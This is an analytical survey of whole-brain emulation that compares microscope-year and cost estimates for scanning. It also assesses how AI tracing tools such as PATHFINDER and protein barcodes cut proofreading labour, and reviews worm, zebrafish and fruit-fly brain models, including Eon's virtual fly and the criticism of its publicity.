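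Results from another microscope better support a figure of this size. Wang and colleagues expanded mouse tissue twofold and put it in a gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light. They imaged the top layer, dissolved it, and repeated the process, covering about 259 cubic millimetres of expanded tissue in ten days. That is roughly 700 million voxels per second, with far smaller voxels than ExA-SPIM's. Twofold expansion was too little to reconstruct some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues estimate that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough, and that a human brain would then take 11,363 microscope-years. This combination is also hypothetical, but it is much closer to what people have done.

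No one has yet scanned a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes, though the memo mistakenly says that 20 of them did it in roughly four years. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that such a scan "would take" that long if each microscope averaged 200 million voxels per second around the clock. Scaled up to a human brain, their projection gives about 190,000 microscope-years.

In a real scan, Shapson-Coe and colleagues took 326 days to image a cubic millimetre of human cortex on a microscope with 61 electron beams (the projection assumes 91). At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.05 million microscope-years, about five and a half times the projection. Two differences explain the whole gap. The microscope recorded more slowly than projected, averaging about 67 million voxels per second, and its voxels were about half the volume of those in the projection, so there were nearly twice as many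 to record.

An appendix written mostly by an AI model also wrongly says that a one-millimetre block of tissue swells to about 16 centimetres on a side. Sixteenfold expansion would make it 1.6 centimetres, so the appendix overstates the volume of gel about a thousandfold. The error doesn't affect the estimate of microscope-years, but it is a reason to check anything else taken from the appendix.

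### Why the estimates differ so much

The table compares the estimates, assuming each project has ten years to scan one human brain. It uses the prices given with each estimate, except for LICONN, where it uses Dalrymple's price of $200,000 per microscope.

| Method | Microscope-years | Instruments for a ten-year scan |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet with elevenfold expansion (Dalrymple) | 6 million | $120 billion |
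| Electron microscopy at the speed of the human cortex scan | 1.05 million | $420 billion |
| LICONN at its measured speed | 900,000 | $18 billion |
| Faster transmission electron microscope, projected | 333,000 | $17 billion |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster, hypothetical | 16,000 | $0.3–0.4 billion |
| Dissolving gel with 4.5-fold expansion, hypothetical | 11,400 | $0.34 billion |
| Synchrotron with elevenfold expansion, hypothetical (Dalrymple) | 3,000 | $3 billion |

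Two of these methods use light-sheet microscopes and expansion, but Dalrymple's estimate is more than 500 times the one for dissolving gel. He starts with a slightly larger volume and expands it elevenfold instead of 4.5-fold, so he has 17 times as much volume to image. He also assumes a microscope that images about a thirtieth as fast. Multiplying these two factors accounts for the difference.

The projection for the faster electron microscope seems to leave out downtime. Its designers expected four of these microscopes, running 65% of the time, to image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. At that pace, imaging a human brain would take nearly 490,000 microscope-years.

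Dalrymple's $3 billion estimate for X-ray imaging starts from the same 1.9 cubic metres of expanded tissue. He estimated that synchrotron imaging took 600 seconds per cubic millimetre and assumed that more research would make it ten times faster. At that speed, one beamline (a single imaging station at a synchrotron) would need about 3,000 years. Finishing in ten years would take 300 beamlines at $10 million each. Part of the assumed improvement may already have happened. Collins gives a speed of up to 0.5 cubic millimetres per minute for current systems, or 120 seconds per cubic millimetre, which is half the speed Dalrymple's estimate requires.

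His elevenfold expansion is more of a problem, because it turns 300-nanometre voxels into 27-nanometre ones, and Collins and colleagues assume that cubic voxels must be smaller than 18 nanometres for tracing. Twentyfold expansion would give 15-nanometre voxels, but the expanded tissue would have six times the volume, which would raise the cost from $3 billion to about $18 billion.

The dialogue also includes an even more optimistic X-ray estimate, that a single beamline could scan a human brain in about a year. Dalrymple says the 75-nanometre voxels it assumes might be enough for a rough connectome but not for measuring synapses. He reckons this resolution accounts for about a factor of ten of the several-thousand-fold difference between the estimates, and guesses that the rest comes from optimism about combining several possible improvements.

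Robert McIntyre, of the company Nectome, gave the lowest cost estimate. According to Foresight Institute's summary of his 2023 workshop talk, a scan including every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. The summary includes no calculation. But Dalrymple credits McIntyre and Michael Andregg with the estimate of around $100 billion, so the two figures presumably describe different methods. $100 million would buy 333 microscopes, which would need 34 years even with dissolving gel. McIntyre would need a method about 34 times cheaper than the cheapest microscope estimate in the table.

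Data storage would put more pressure on that budget. Collins and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would fill 206 exabytes, or about $2.3 billion worth of hard disks at 2023 prices. If the 128-fold compression that one group achieved on electron microscope images also worked on these images, the disks would cost under $20 million.

These estimates cover how much equipment a scan would take, but they don't predict when anyone will pay for it, and most leave out staff, failed attempts and the development of the method. They also extrapolate a very long way. The LICONN sample was less than a billionth of a human brain, and an error rate that is tolerable in a sample that small could ruin a scan of a whole brain. The estimates assume that technicians can cut, stain and image every piece without losing any. They can't show whether a finished scan would contain enough information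 to build an emulation. That depends partly on which molecules the scan has to record.

### Which molecules a scan has to record

In the dialogue, Dalrymple first argues that a scan can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. People can react within a fraction of a second, so neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so all other signalling has to be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. A scan therefore needs to capture the membranes and synapses, but can ignore things like the chemical marks on a cell's DNA.

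Dalrymple disagrees with those who conclude that the shapes of the cells and their connections are enough to emulate a brain, because much of the signalling depends on proteins embedded in the membranes. Some of these proteins turn a chemical signal into a current, while others shape the electrical pulse or end it. They differ in how fast they act and which ions they respond to, and he would bet that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter. He also thinks the brain stores much of its memory in the relative densities of receptors at its synapses, which would mean that two brains with identical wiring could hold different memories.

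Dalrymple is about 70% confident that membrane proteins will be a blocker for the project, and about 30% confident that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, will be. These are one person's guesses, and the argument behind them may leave out too much. A commenter objects that most of the thinking that people care about takes minutes rather than seconds, which is long enough for slower chemical changes to matter. Byrnes's example of taste aversion, which depends on molecular processes lasting hours, supports this objection.

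The number of different molecules a scan must record has a large effect on its cost, because light microscopes can distinguish many more than X-ray microscopes can. Fluorescent dyes come in many colours, so a light microscope can record several labelled proteins at once. Dalrymple explains that an X-ray microscope has far fewer usable labels, since each label would need different atoms and a synchrotron beam has a single wavelength. If a scan must record dozens of proteins throughout the brain, his $3 billion X-ray option probably won't work.

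Dalrymple suggests two ways to label more proteins. Technicians could attach one set of tags, image them, wash them out and repeat with another set. Or chemists could join several dyes into one multicoloured tag, which he thinks might work, though he says chemistry is his weak point. Researchers have since made progress on the first approach. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Kang and colleagues used repeated rounds of antibodies to see more than 20 proteins in one mouse brain specimen, with the rounds typically aligned to within 25–39 nanometres. But the specimen was small, and every round requires more staining and imaging. If a microscope could record five proteins per pass, 20 proteins would take four passes. On Dalrymple's figures, that would require either $480 billion of microscopes or 40 years of scanning.

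The project would be far easier if researchers could predict the proteins from what they can already see. Dalrymple mentions neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's hypothesis that the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell, that each type behaves much the same at every synapse, and that shape is enough to tell the types apart. Dalrymple doubts this because synapses change as the brain learns, but he says the size of a synapse may reveal its strength. If it does, researchers could use X-rays for the whole brain.

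To find out whether shape predicts receptor density, researchers would first have to measure the receptors. They could use expansion microscopy on samples from every brain area and learn how the two are related in each type of cell. If the relationship were reliable, they would need this slow method only for those samples. An early result from LICONN is somewhat encouraging. Tavakoli's group trained a neural network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structural images alone, and it was accurate on images it hadn't seen. But those proteins mainly mark where a synapse is and what kind it is. Predicting how many receptors of each type it contains could be much harder.

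Zanichelli and colleagues propose a more direct test: record the activity of neurons in a living animal, then expand the same tissue and measure the receptors. The results would show how few labels researchers could use and still predict how a synapse behaves. A few small studies of this kind could settle whether a human scan needs a handful of labels or dozens, so they seem a much better use of money at this stage than building many microscopes.

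### What AI can shorten

AI can reduce the physical work by predicting molecules from images, since proteins that software can infer don't need to be stained. Dalrymple also expects AI to help with adaptive imaging, in which software directs the microscope to where more data would be most useful. For example, a microscope might scan a region quickly, then rescan only the places where the tracing was uncertain. He ranks adaptive imaging as harder to automate than tracing neurons or modelling their activity, but easier than engineering new microscopes and sample-handling machines.

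Better instruments could save more time than anything else. The faster electron microscope in the table gained much of its speed by deflecting the beam across nine image tiles before moving the sample, which eliminated eight of every nine mechanical movements. It should be 7 to 11 times as fast as a transmission system from 2020, depending on the allowance for downtime. For X-rays, Collins calculates that speed rises with the square of the detector's width. A detector twice as wide and twice as tall captures eight times the volume but needs only twice as many views, so it works four times as fast. AI systems that are good at engineering could plausibly find more improvements like these, though someone would still have to build and test them.

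Robots could take over much of the sample handling. The LessWrong memo allows about 1.5 hours of hands-on work for each of 1.2 million tissue blocks, or roughly 900 person-years in total. Dalrymple thinks the hardest part to automate is planning the manufacture of the microscopes and handling breakdowns and repairs across such a large operation. He says this would take something close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots without human help.

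AI can't do much to speed up the chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an expansion protocol for sections 50–70 micrometres thick that takes four to five days, most of which the memo attributes to waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. The time a chemical needs to diffuse through tissue rises with roughly the square of the thickness, so a one-millimetre block could take far longer. Thinner sections would be quicker but would leave technicians with many more pieces to handle. The memo puts the minimum for chemical preparation at several weeks, however much equipment a project has. AI might help find faster-acting chemicals, but testing each candidate would involve the same slow steps.

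Electron microscopy has a different physical limit, which is how long it takes to slice the brain. Collins and colleagues estimate that 200 automatic slicing machines would need more than 11 years to section a human brain.

The few weeks of chemistry that expansion microscopy requires would hardly matter in a project that takes years. The number of instruments is the bigger constraint. According to the memo, which cites no source, the world makes a few hundred research light-sheet and confocal microscopes a year. At that rate, it would take several years to make the 1,600 needed for a ten-year scan under the memo's optimistic estimate, and centuries to make the 90,000 needed at LICONN's measured speed. Factories could expand, but only if someone ordered the microscopes.

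## Interpreting the scans: how far AI has already cut the labour

A finished scan is a stack of images, and turning those images into a connectome has usually cost much more than making them. This is where AI has saved emulation researchers the most work so far. The evidence for these savings is also better than for scanning, because researchers have measured some of them on real tissue.

### How software traces a neuron

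A common method uses what Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, call an affinity graph. A typical pipeline built on it works like this:

1. Software aligns the images into a single three-dimensional volume.
2. A neural network scores pairs of nearby voxels by how likely they are to belong to the same cell. It has learned to do this from tissue in which people marked the neurons by hand. Two voxels on opposite sides of a membrane should get a low score, however close they are.
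3. Another program groups the voxels into segments, joining pairs with high scores and cutting between pairs with low ones. This step is called segmentation.
4. The settings favour cutting, so each neuron starts out in many pieces. The software then joins the pieces that seem to belong together.
5. A separate network finds the synapses, and the software assigns them to the neurons they connect.
6. Proofreaders correct the remaining mistakes.

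Most of the mistakes are wrong splits and wrong merges, which *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) calls split errors and merge errors. Merge errors usually do more damage. Suppose the axons of neurons A and B touch, and the software joins them. If each axon makes 1,000 synapses, the map now shows one cell with 2,000, and every neuron that receives signals from B seems to receive them from A as well. If A excites its targets and B inhibits them, a model built from the map will get the effects of half the merged cell's synapses backwards. A third neuron wrongly joined to B would also become part of A. A split only leaves a loose piece whose synapses are missing from the circuit until someone reattaches it. Designers therefore prefer software that errs towards splitting.

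### What tracing cost before 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent larval zebrafish projects have cost roughly $100 each neuron. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives about $5 million for the worm and $10 million for a fish, which has over 300 times as many neurons. The fish figure may still rise, because the proofreading was unfinished in 2025.

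Mammalian neurons are harder to reconstruct because they are larger and have more complicated shapes. The MICrONS consortium imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. Park and colleagues report that correcting roughly 1,500 of the cells took more than a million edits, or about 700 per cell. The cubic millimetre of human cortex needed over 3.5 hours of correction per neuron. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

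In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, published an estimate of the cost and time needed to map a whole mouse brain. According to Asimov Press, the estimate was $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years in total. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops brain-mapping methods, adapted this into a yearly budget, with $300 million for five years of imaging, $400 million a year for two years of aligning and segmenting the images, and about $2 billion a year for proofreading. If the whole project took 17 years, proofreading would take ten of them and cost about $20 billion. E11 Bio says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, though at the low end of Wellcome's range it would be nearer 88%.

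### PATHFINDER

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, tackles the fourth step, joining the pieces. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. PATHFINDER starts with tissue that an earlier network has divided into too many pieces and searches through possible ways to join them. A classifier called SHAPE checks whether each result looks like a real piece of neuron, using 8,192 points on its surface, all within 10 micrometres of a central point. Its developers trained SHAPE on real axon fragments and on fakes made by sticking two different fragments together, so it learned to recognise merge errors by their shape.

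The tests used a volume of mouse cortex in which people had already proofread every neurite (an axon or dendrite). SHAPE was trained on 1,795 of the axons, and the researchers kept 263 for validation. PATHFINDER's developers report that it makes about a tenth as many axon errors as the best earlier method. In Rieger and colleagues' tests, it left 0.79 errors per millimetre, splits and merges combined. All the axons came from the same volume, so the result doesn't show how well PATHFINDER would do in another part of the brain or on tissue with a poorer stain.

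PATHFINDER's developers also say that it lets proofreaders get through up to 84 times as much tissue per hour. They base this on earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, not on a test of teams correcting the same tissue with and without the software. Rieger and colleagues divide Wellcome's lower workload estimate of 300,000 person-years by 84 and get about 3,600.

Even the estimate of 3,600 person-years may be too low. Rieger and colleagues say that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of wiring. If it contains four kilometres, PATHFINDER would leave about 3.2 million errors in each cubic millimetre and 1.6 billion in a 500-cubic-millimetre brain. At 2,000 working hours a year, 3,600 person-years would allow about 16 seconds per error. That seems very little time to find, understand and repair a mistake. The job will take longer unless many of the errors are trivial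 or proofreaders can safely ignore them.

Rieger's group then tried to improve SHAPE with artificial data. Their model, MoGen, turns random clouds of points into realistic pieces of neuron. When they replaced 10% of the fake merges in SHAPE's training set with generated ones, PATHFINDER's error rate fell by 4.4%, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre. They estimate that this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, several times the total proofreading labour of recent insect connectomes. But a classifier trained with only synthetic data in place of the real examples scored 67% in validation, compared with 94% with real data, so the software still depends on neurons that people have corrected by hand.

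Other groups are automating the corrections themselves. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a model on past proofreading of a male fruit fly's nervous system. They found that it could have secured 90% of the merges for 20% of the effort, and used it to make 200,000 merges automatically. Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025), in *ConnectomeBench*, tested whether general-purpose language models can proofread. *ConnectomeBench2*, a follow-up by Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), instead trained a specialised image model on 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and claims human-level accuracy across species. This is encouraging, because every correction people make can help train the next model. But a whole brain would need a huge number of these decisions, and even human-level accuracy could leave many mistakes.

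### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, labels neurons before imaging to make them easier to tell apart. Park and colleagues made 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, each with a different tag, and put the genes for them into viruses. They injected a mixture of the viruses into the hippocampus of living mice. Each infected neuron picked up a random selection of the genes and filled with the matching proteins. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible combinations, or barcodes, with at least one tag.

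At least three weeks later, the team fixed the brains and expanded slices of them fivefold. Over 12 rounds, they stained and imaged the tags a few at a time, along with five proteins found at synapses. The finished volume was about 10 million cubic micrometres, or a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

Software can use the barcode to follow a neuron across a gap. If an axon disappears into a damaged section and two axons come out on the other side, the right one should have the same barcode. Park and colleagues report that PRISM traced about eight times as far without an error as a network given only one colour. The number of edits needed to correct the first segmentation fell from 1,466 to 690.

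Barcode matching then fixed many of the remaining splits, but also caused some merges. In the region where Park and colleagues tested it, a standard measure of split errors fell from 0.144 to 0.057, while the same measure for merges rose from 0.010 to 0.029. Overall accuracy improved a good deal, but merges usually do more harm to a circuit than splits do, so the circuit map may have improved less than overall accuracy did.

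PRISM can't yet produce a complete connectome. Only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the volume had a barcode, and about a fifth of those shared theirs with another cell. Simulations suggest that in a group of 5,000 cells, about half would have a unique barcode. Repeats matter less when the cells are far apart, and Park and colleagues think that 30 tags could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. Their factor of eight compares PRISM with single-colour tracing of the same tissue, not with the best tracing from electron microscopy, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by PATHFINDER's 84.

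Barcodes would be much harder to use in people. The viruses have to reach living neurons weeks before the brain is fixed, so the method can't help with an already preserved brain. Anyone who wanted a barcoded emulation would have to let technicians infect neurons throughout their brain while they were alive.

### A mouse connectome for $100 million

Asimov Press's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that researchers could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. It bases this on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. The essay's author had spent the previous year working on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. E11 Bio had already forecast that PRISM could make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper, which would reduce Wellcome's estimate to about $80–220 million. E11 Bio has an obvious interest in its own method, and it made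 the forecast before publishing its results.

The table compares the costs per neuron. The Wellcome row includes E11 Bio's figure for aligning and segmenting the images.

| Connectome | Neurons | Total cost | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, original | about 300 | about $5 million | $16,500 |
| Larval zebrafish, recent | about 100,000 | about $10 million | $100 |
| Mouse, Wellcome estimate (2023) | 70 million | $8–22 billion | $114–316 |
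| Mouse, Asimov Press estimate | 70 million | $100 million | $1.43 |

The $100 million budget looks optimistic, and a few hundred million would be easier to defend. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 gives $83–250 million, which could use up the whole budget. At the speed the LICONN group measured, imaging a mouse brain would take about 385 microscope-years, so 77 microscopes could finish in five years and would cost about $15 million. Even with the lowest proofreading figure, that leaves $2 million for aligning and segmenting the images, which cost $800 million in E11 Bio's version of the Wellcome budget. To stay within $100 million, the project would need much cheaper computing, or barcodes that reduced proofreading well beyond what PATHFINDER achieves.

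Asimov Press also says that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour, which appears to be the rate for a person working with its help. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, which closely matches Rieger and colleagues' calculation. A five-year project that left two years for proofreading would need nearly 1,900 full-time proofreaders.

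The 2026 results don't support the estimate very strongly. Januszewski and Rieger, who work on Google's tracing software, wrote in April 2026 that whole mammal brains remain "far out of reach" and that proofreading is still the slowest step. Their remark comes from a blog post and is not a cost estimate, but they know PATHFINDER's limits better than most people do.

Current mouse projects also cost far more for their size. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Harvard-led plan to map 10 cubic millimetres of hippocampus for $33 million, or $3.3 million per cubic millimetre, compared with $0.2 million under the $100 million estimate. Some of the difference is the one-time cost of developing new methods. The Allen Institute plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres over five years, using two electron microscopes with 91 beams each. If the project succeeds, it will be a good test of automatic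 tracing at ten times the scale of MICrONS, but it won't test barcodes or expansion.

### How much of the saving comes from AI

Nobody has measured how much of the fall in cost from $16,500 to $100 per neuron came from AI. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the fall to both faster electron microscopes and automatic tracing. AI was clearly necessary, since people traced the worm by hand over 16 years and the fish has hundreds of times as many neurons. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a 2026 review, credits deep learning with making tracing practical in volumes as large as a fly brain or a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

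The mouse estimates are easier to divide up, because PATHFINDER works on ordinary electron microscope images and needs no new chemistry. If it cut proofreading 84-fold and nothing else changed, the total cost would fall from $8–22 billion to about $1.1–1.35 billion. That reduction is 88–94% of the saving needed to reach $100 million. The remaining $1 billion or so in savings would have to come from cheaper imaging and computing. Expansion microscopy could supply most of the saving on imaging, while better segmentation software would count as a further gain from AI.

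With barcodes, the contributions of the chemistry and the AI are harder to separate, but Park and colleagues tested several versions of their software on the same tissue. With a single colour, the error score was 0.336. Giving the network all the raw barcode images reduced it to 0.251, and adding networks that cleaned up the barcodes and learned to tell them apart reduced it to 0.163. So about half of the improvement came from adding the barcode images and half from better software. Averaging the raw images into a single grey one worked as well as keeping them separate (0.246), which suggests that the first improvement came mostly from a clearer picture and little from the barcodes themselves.

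### What cheaper tracing leaves undone

Long axons remain a problem. At 0.79 errors per millimetre, an axon with 50 millimetres of branches would contain about 40 errors, and proofreaders would have to correct most of them before they could trust its connections. Human brains would also need far more work than mouse brains. Even if PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain carried over, the 300 billion hours of proofreading for a human brain would fall only to 3.6 billion. A team of 1,000 people could do about 20 million hours in ten years, so the software would have to improve roughly another 180-fold for them to finish in that time.

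Storage is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a mouse brain imaged with 10-nanometre voxels would fill about an exabyte. Storing this uncompressed would cost about $11 million at the disk prices Collins and colleagues used for a human brain. A project costing hundreds of millions could afford that, though researchers would also have to move and process the data.

The missing molecular data is a more serious gap, because proofreading can't restore what the microscope didn't record. Park and colleagues found about 9 million synapses in their volume and could tell excitatory from inhibitory ones, but they used only five synaptic markers, and Dalrymple thinks dozens of proteins may matter.

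AI has already changed which parts of the work are expensive. In the mouse budget, an 84-fold gain in proofreading efficiency would cut its share of the cost from about 90% to between 8% and 19%. Making proofreading another ten times cheaper would save at most 17% of the remaining cost. A project with that budget would gain more from cheaper computing and imaging, or from spending the money on molecular labels and recordings of living brains, which provide information that modellers need and a wiring diagram lacks.

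## Building and testing models: results from worms, fish, flies and mice

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but to run it as a program, modellers also need to know how strongly each synapse affects the next neuron, how quickly each neuron's charge leaks away, and how much charge makes it fire. Electron microscope images show very little of this, so modellers measure some of the values, borrow others from related animals, and adjust the rest until the model produces the results they want.

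If a team adjusts a model until it crawls like a worm, the crawling shows only that the adjustments worked. Behaviour that the team didn't adjust the model to produce is much better evidence that it works the way the animal does.

### The worm

Biologist John White's team published the worm's connectome in 1986, and nobody has produced a faithful emulation since. Asterisk describes the early attempts. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. The team didn't know the electrical properties of the worm's neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. Dalrymple, who also worked on the worm, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave up the project a year later. OpenWorm, an open-source project started in 2011, has a virtual worm that can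 crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that its neurons send signals to the body and get none back.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does have this feedback. It includes 136 of the worm's about 300 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. Zhao's team checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real worms and used groups of similar neurons to set the parameters for the others. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium imaging data, which is recorded by making neurons glow when active. The finished model drives a body with 96 muscles and zigzags towards a chemical, as a real worm does.

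The model matches real neural activity fairly loosely. Zhao's team measured how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together, and the model's mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team had also optimised the model to produce realistic activity, so this figure is better evidence of how well the fitting worked than of how the model would do on new data. The zigzagging is a better test, but it is only one behaviour.

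Part of the problem is that researchers still lack data from living worms. To measure a neuron's electrical properties directly, they have to place an electrode on it by hand, and Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once. Calcium imaging can cover about 150 neurons in the head of a moving worm, but in one of the largest studies each session lasted only 16 minutes, with fewer than two readings per second.

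Worm neurons also communicate in ways that the connectome doesn't show. Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons and measured how others responded across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that can carry such signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that no worm model includes them.

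In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, MIT researcher Davy Deng concludes from past work on the worm that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. He is probably right about the worm, but it may be unusually hard to simulate for an animal its size. Few of its neurons are thought to fire the all-or-nothing spikes that most fly and human neurons use, and it relies heavily on signals that travel outside synapses.

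### Why recordings don't settle the parameters

More recordings won't necessarily solve the problem, because models with different parameters can produce the same activity. Suppose neuron C receives signals from neurons A and B, and its activity is

c = w₁a + w₂b

where a and b are the activities of A and B, and w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of their connections to C. If A and B always fire together in the recordings, then a = b, and c = (w₁ + w₂)a. A modeller who finds that c is always 4a knows only that the two strengths add up to 4. They could be 3 and 1, or 0 and 4, or even 5 and −1, which would mean that B inhibits C. All three models fit the recordings perfectly, but they make different predictions if A ever fires without B.

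A connectome rules out some of these models. If A has no synapse onto C, for example, w₁ is probably zero. If both neurons have synapses onto C and both excite it, the strengths could still be 3 and 1 or 2 and 2. To find out, an experimenter can silence B and see whether C's activity falls to 3a or 2a. Perturbation experiments like this often use optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons light-sensitive proteins so that light can switch the neurons on or off.

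Testing every pair of neurons this way is impractical in anything much larger than a worm. A fly brain's 140,000 neurons make roughly 20 billion pairs. Pospisil and colleagues suggest testing only the pairs that share a synapse, which are about 0.01% of the total, or two million. This works only if neurons without a shared synapse have little direct effect on each other, and Randi's results show that that assumption is often false in worms.

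Light can't reach deep enough into a mouse or human brain to record every neuron, so Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring everything in small animals, learning how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and using that relationship to fill in the parameters for larger brains. The plan seems sensible, but nobody knows whether a relationship learned in flies or fish would hold in people.

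### Predicting activity in a fish

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record most of the brain at once. For a benchmark called ZAPBench, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, at roughly one reading per second. They held the fish's head in place and showed it nine kinds of visual scene, such as moving stripes and flashes of light. The benchmark tests how well models can predict the fish's neural activity from a stretch of earlier activity.

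Immer and colleagues trained a neural network on raw video of the brain, using about 1.4 hours of recordings from eight of the nine conditions, and tested it on the rest. When given only a short stretch of past activity, the network beat models that used a separate trace for each neuron. With a longer stretch, the two approaches did about equally well. In the ninth condition, which was left out of training, the network predicted the next reading better than it predicted later ones. Training it first on two other fish didn't help, though Zanichelli and colleagues caution that this was a single early attempt.

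The network has no body and uses no wiring data, so it is a simulation of brain activity, not an emulation. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that it predicts individual spikes correctly, because the fastest neurons in these fish fire about a hundred times for every reading the microscope took. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected a connectome of the same fish to be ready in about a year. Researchers could then run an unusually clean experiment, comparing predictions for one animal with and without its wiring data.

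Wiring has already helped predict neural activity in a smaller part of the fish brain. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 brainstem neurons, many of them involved in controlling the eyes, and built a very simple model in which a connection's strength depended on its number of synapses. The map came from one fish, but the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position.

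### A fly brain with one fitted number

The strongest evidence for what wiring can do comes from a fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It includes about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs while the total gradually leaks away, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

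w = sᵢ × nᵢⱼ × W

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron i to neuron j in the connectome, and sᵢ is +1 if software predicts that neuron i excites its targets or −1 if it predicts that neuron i inhibits them. W is the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain.

W was the only number Shiu's team fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the tube through which the fly eats. They took the other constants, such as the rate at which charge leaks away, from earlier studies.

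They then tested the model on feeding and antennal grooming, comparing its predictions with calcium imaging and with experiments that silenced or activated neurons in real flies. The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions. Since the team had tuned only one number, and only on the sugar circuit, most of this success must have come from the wiring and the predicted signs.

However, the model has no gap junctions and no learning. Its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation. Both main test circuits were already well understood, so the 91% may not carry over to the rest of the brain.

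Press coverage often gives a figure of 95% instead. In a post republished by Human Progress, Eon Systems co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross writes that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Futurism repeated the number without explaining what was counted. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, Eon's Michael Andregg put the accuracy at 91%, which matches the published tests. Those tests checked which neurons respond to a stimulus and which ones a behaviour depends on. Neither percentage measures how often a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

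### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain, wired neuron-to-neuron from electron microscopy data". He also claimed it was the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours.

The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined Shiu's brain model with an existing model of the fly's visual system and a published virtual body called NeuroMechFly. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

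1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Touching sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converts their activity into simple instructions, such as "turn" or "walk faster".
4. Separate controllers turn the instructions into leg movements. The movements change what the fly senses, and the process starts again.

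The video looks lifelike mainly because of the controllers. Their developers had already trained them to imitate the movements of real flies, so the coordination of the legs doesn't come from the connectome. The brain model influences when the fly grooms, eats or turns, but only through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from a real fly's brain to its body. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron in that handful affects the body. Eon describes the visual input as "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

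Shiu's model could already produce the brain activity for feeding and grooming without a body. Eon connected the model to a body, so that the fly's movements affect what it senses next. This is useful engineering, but Eon cautions against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

Many neuroscientists objected to the publicity. Aran Nayebi, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge in an article that TechYes reposted that the group was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, and that the model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths. This criticism is slightly unfair because the model uses predicted neurotransmitters, but no one has measured its connection strengths. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, says in Mindplex's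 *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

Other critics asked for specific evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* lists some of their questions, including whether the model had the "bump" of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as a real fly changes direction. This would be a good test because the bump is a known feature of the fly's brain that a body controller couldn't produce.

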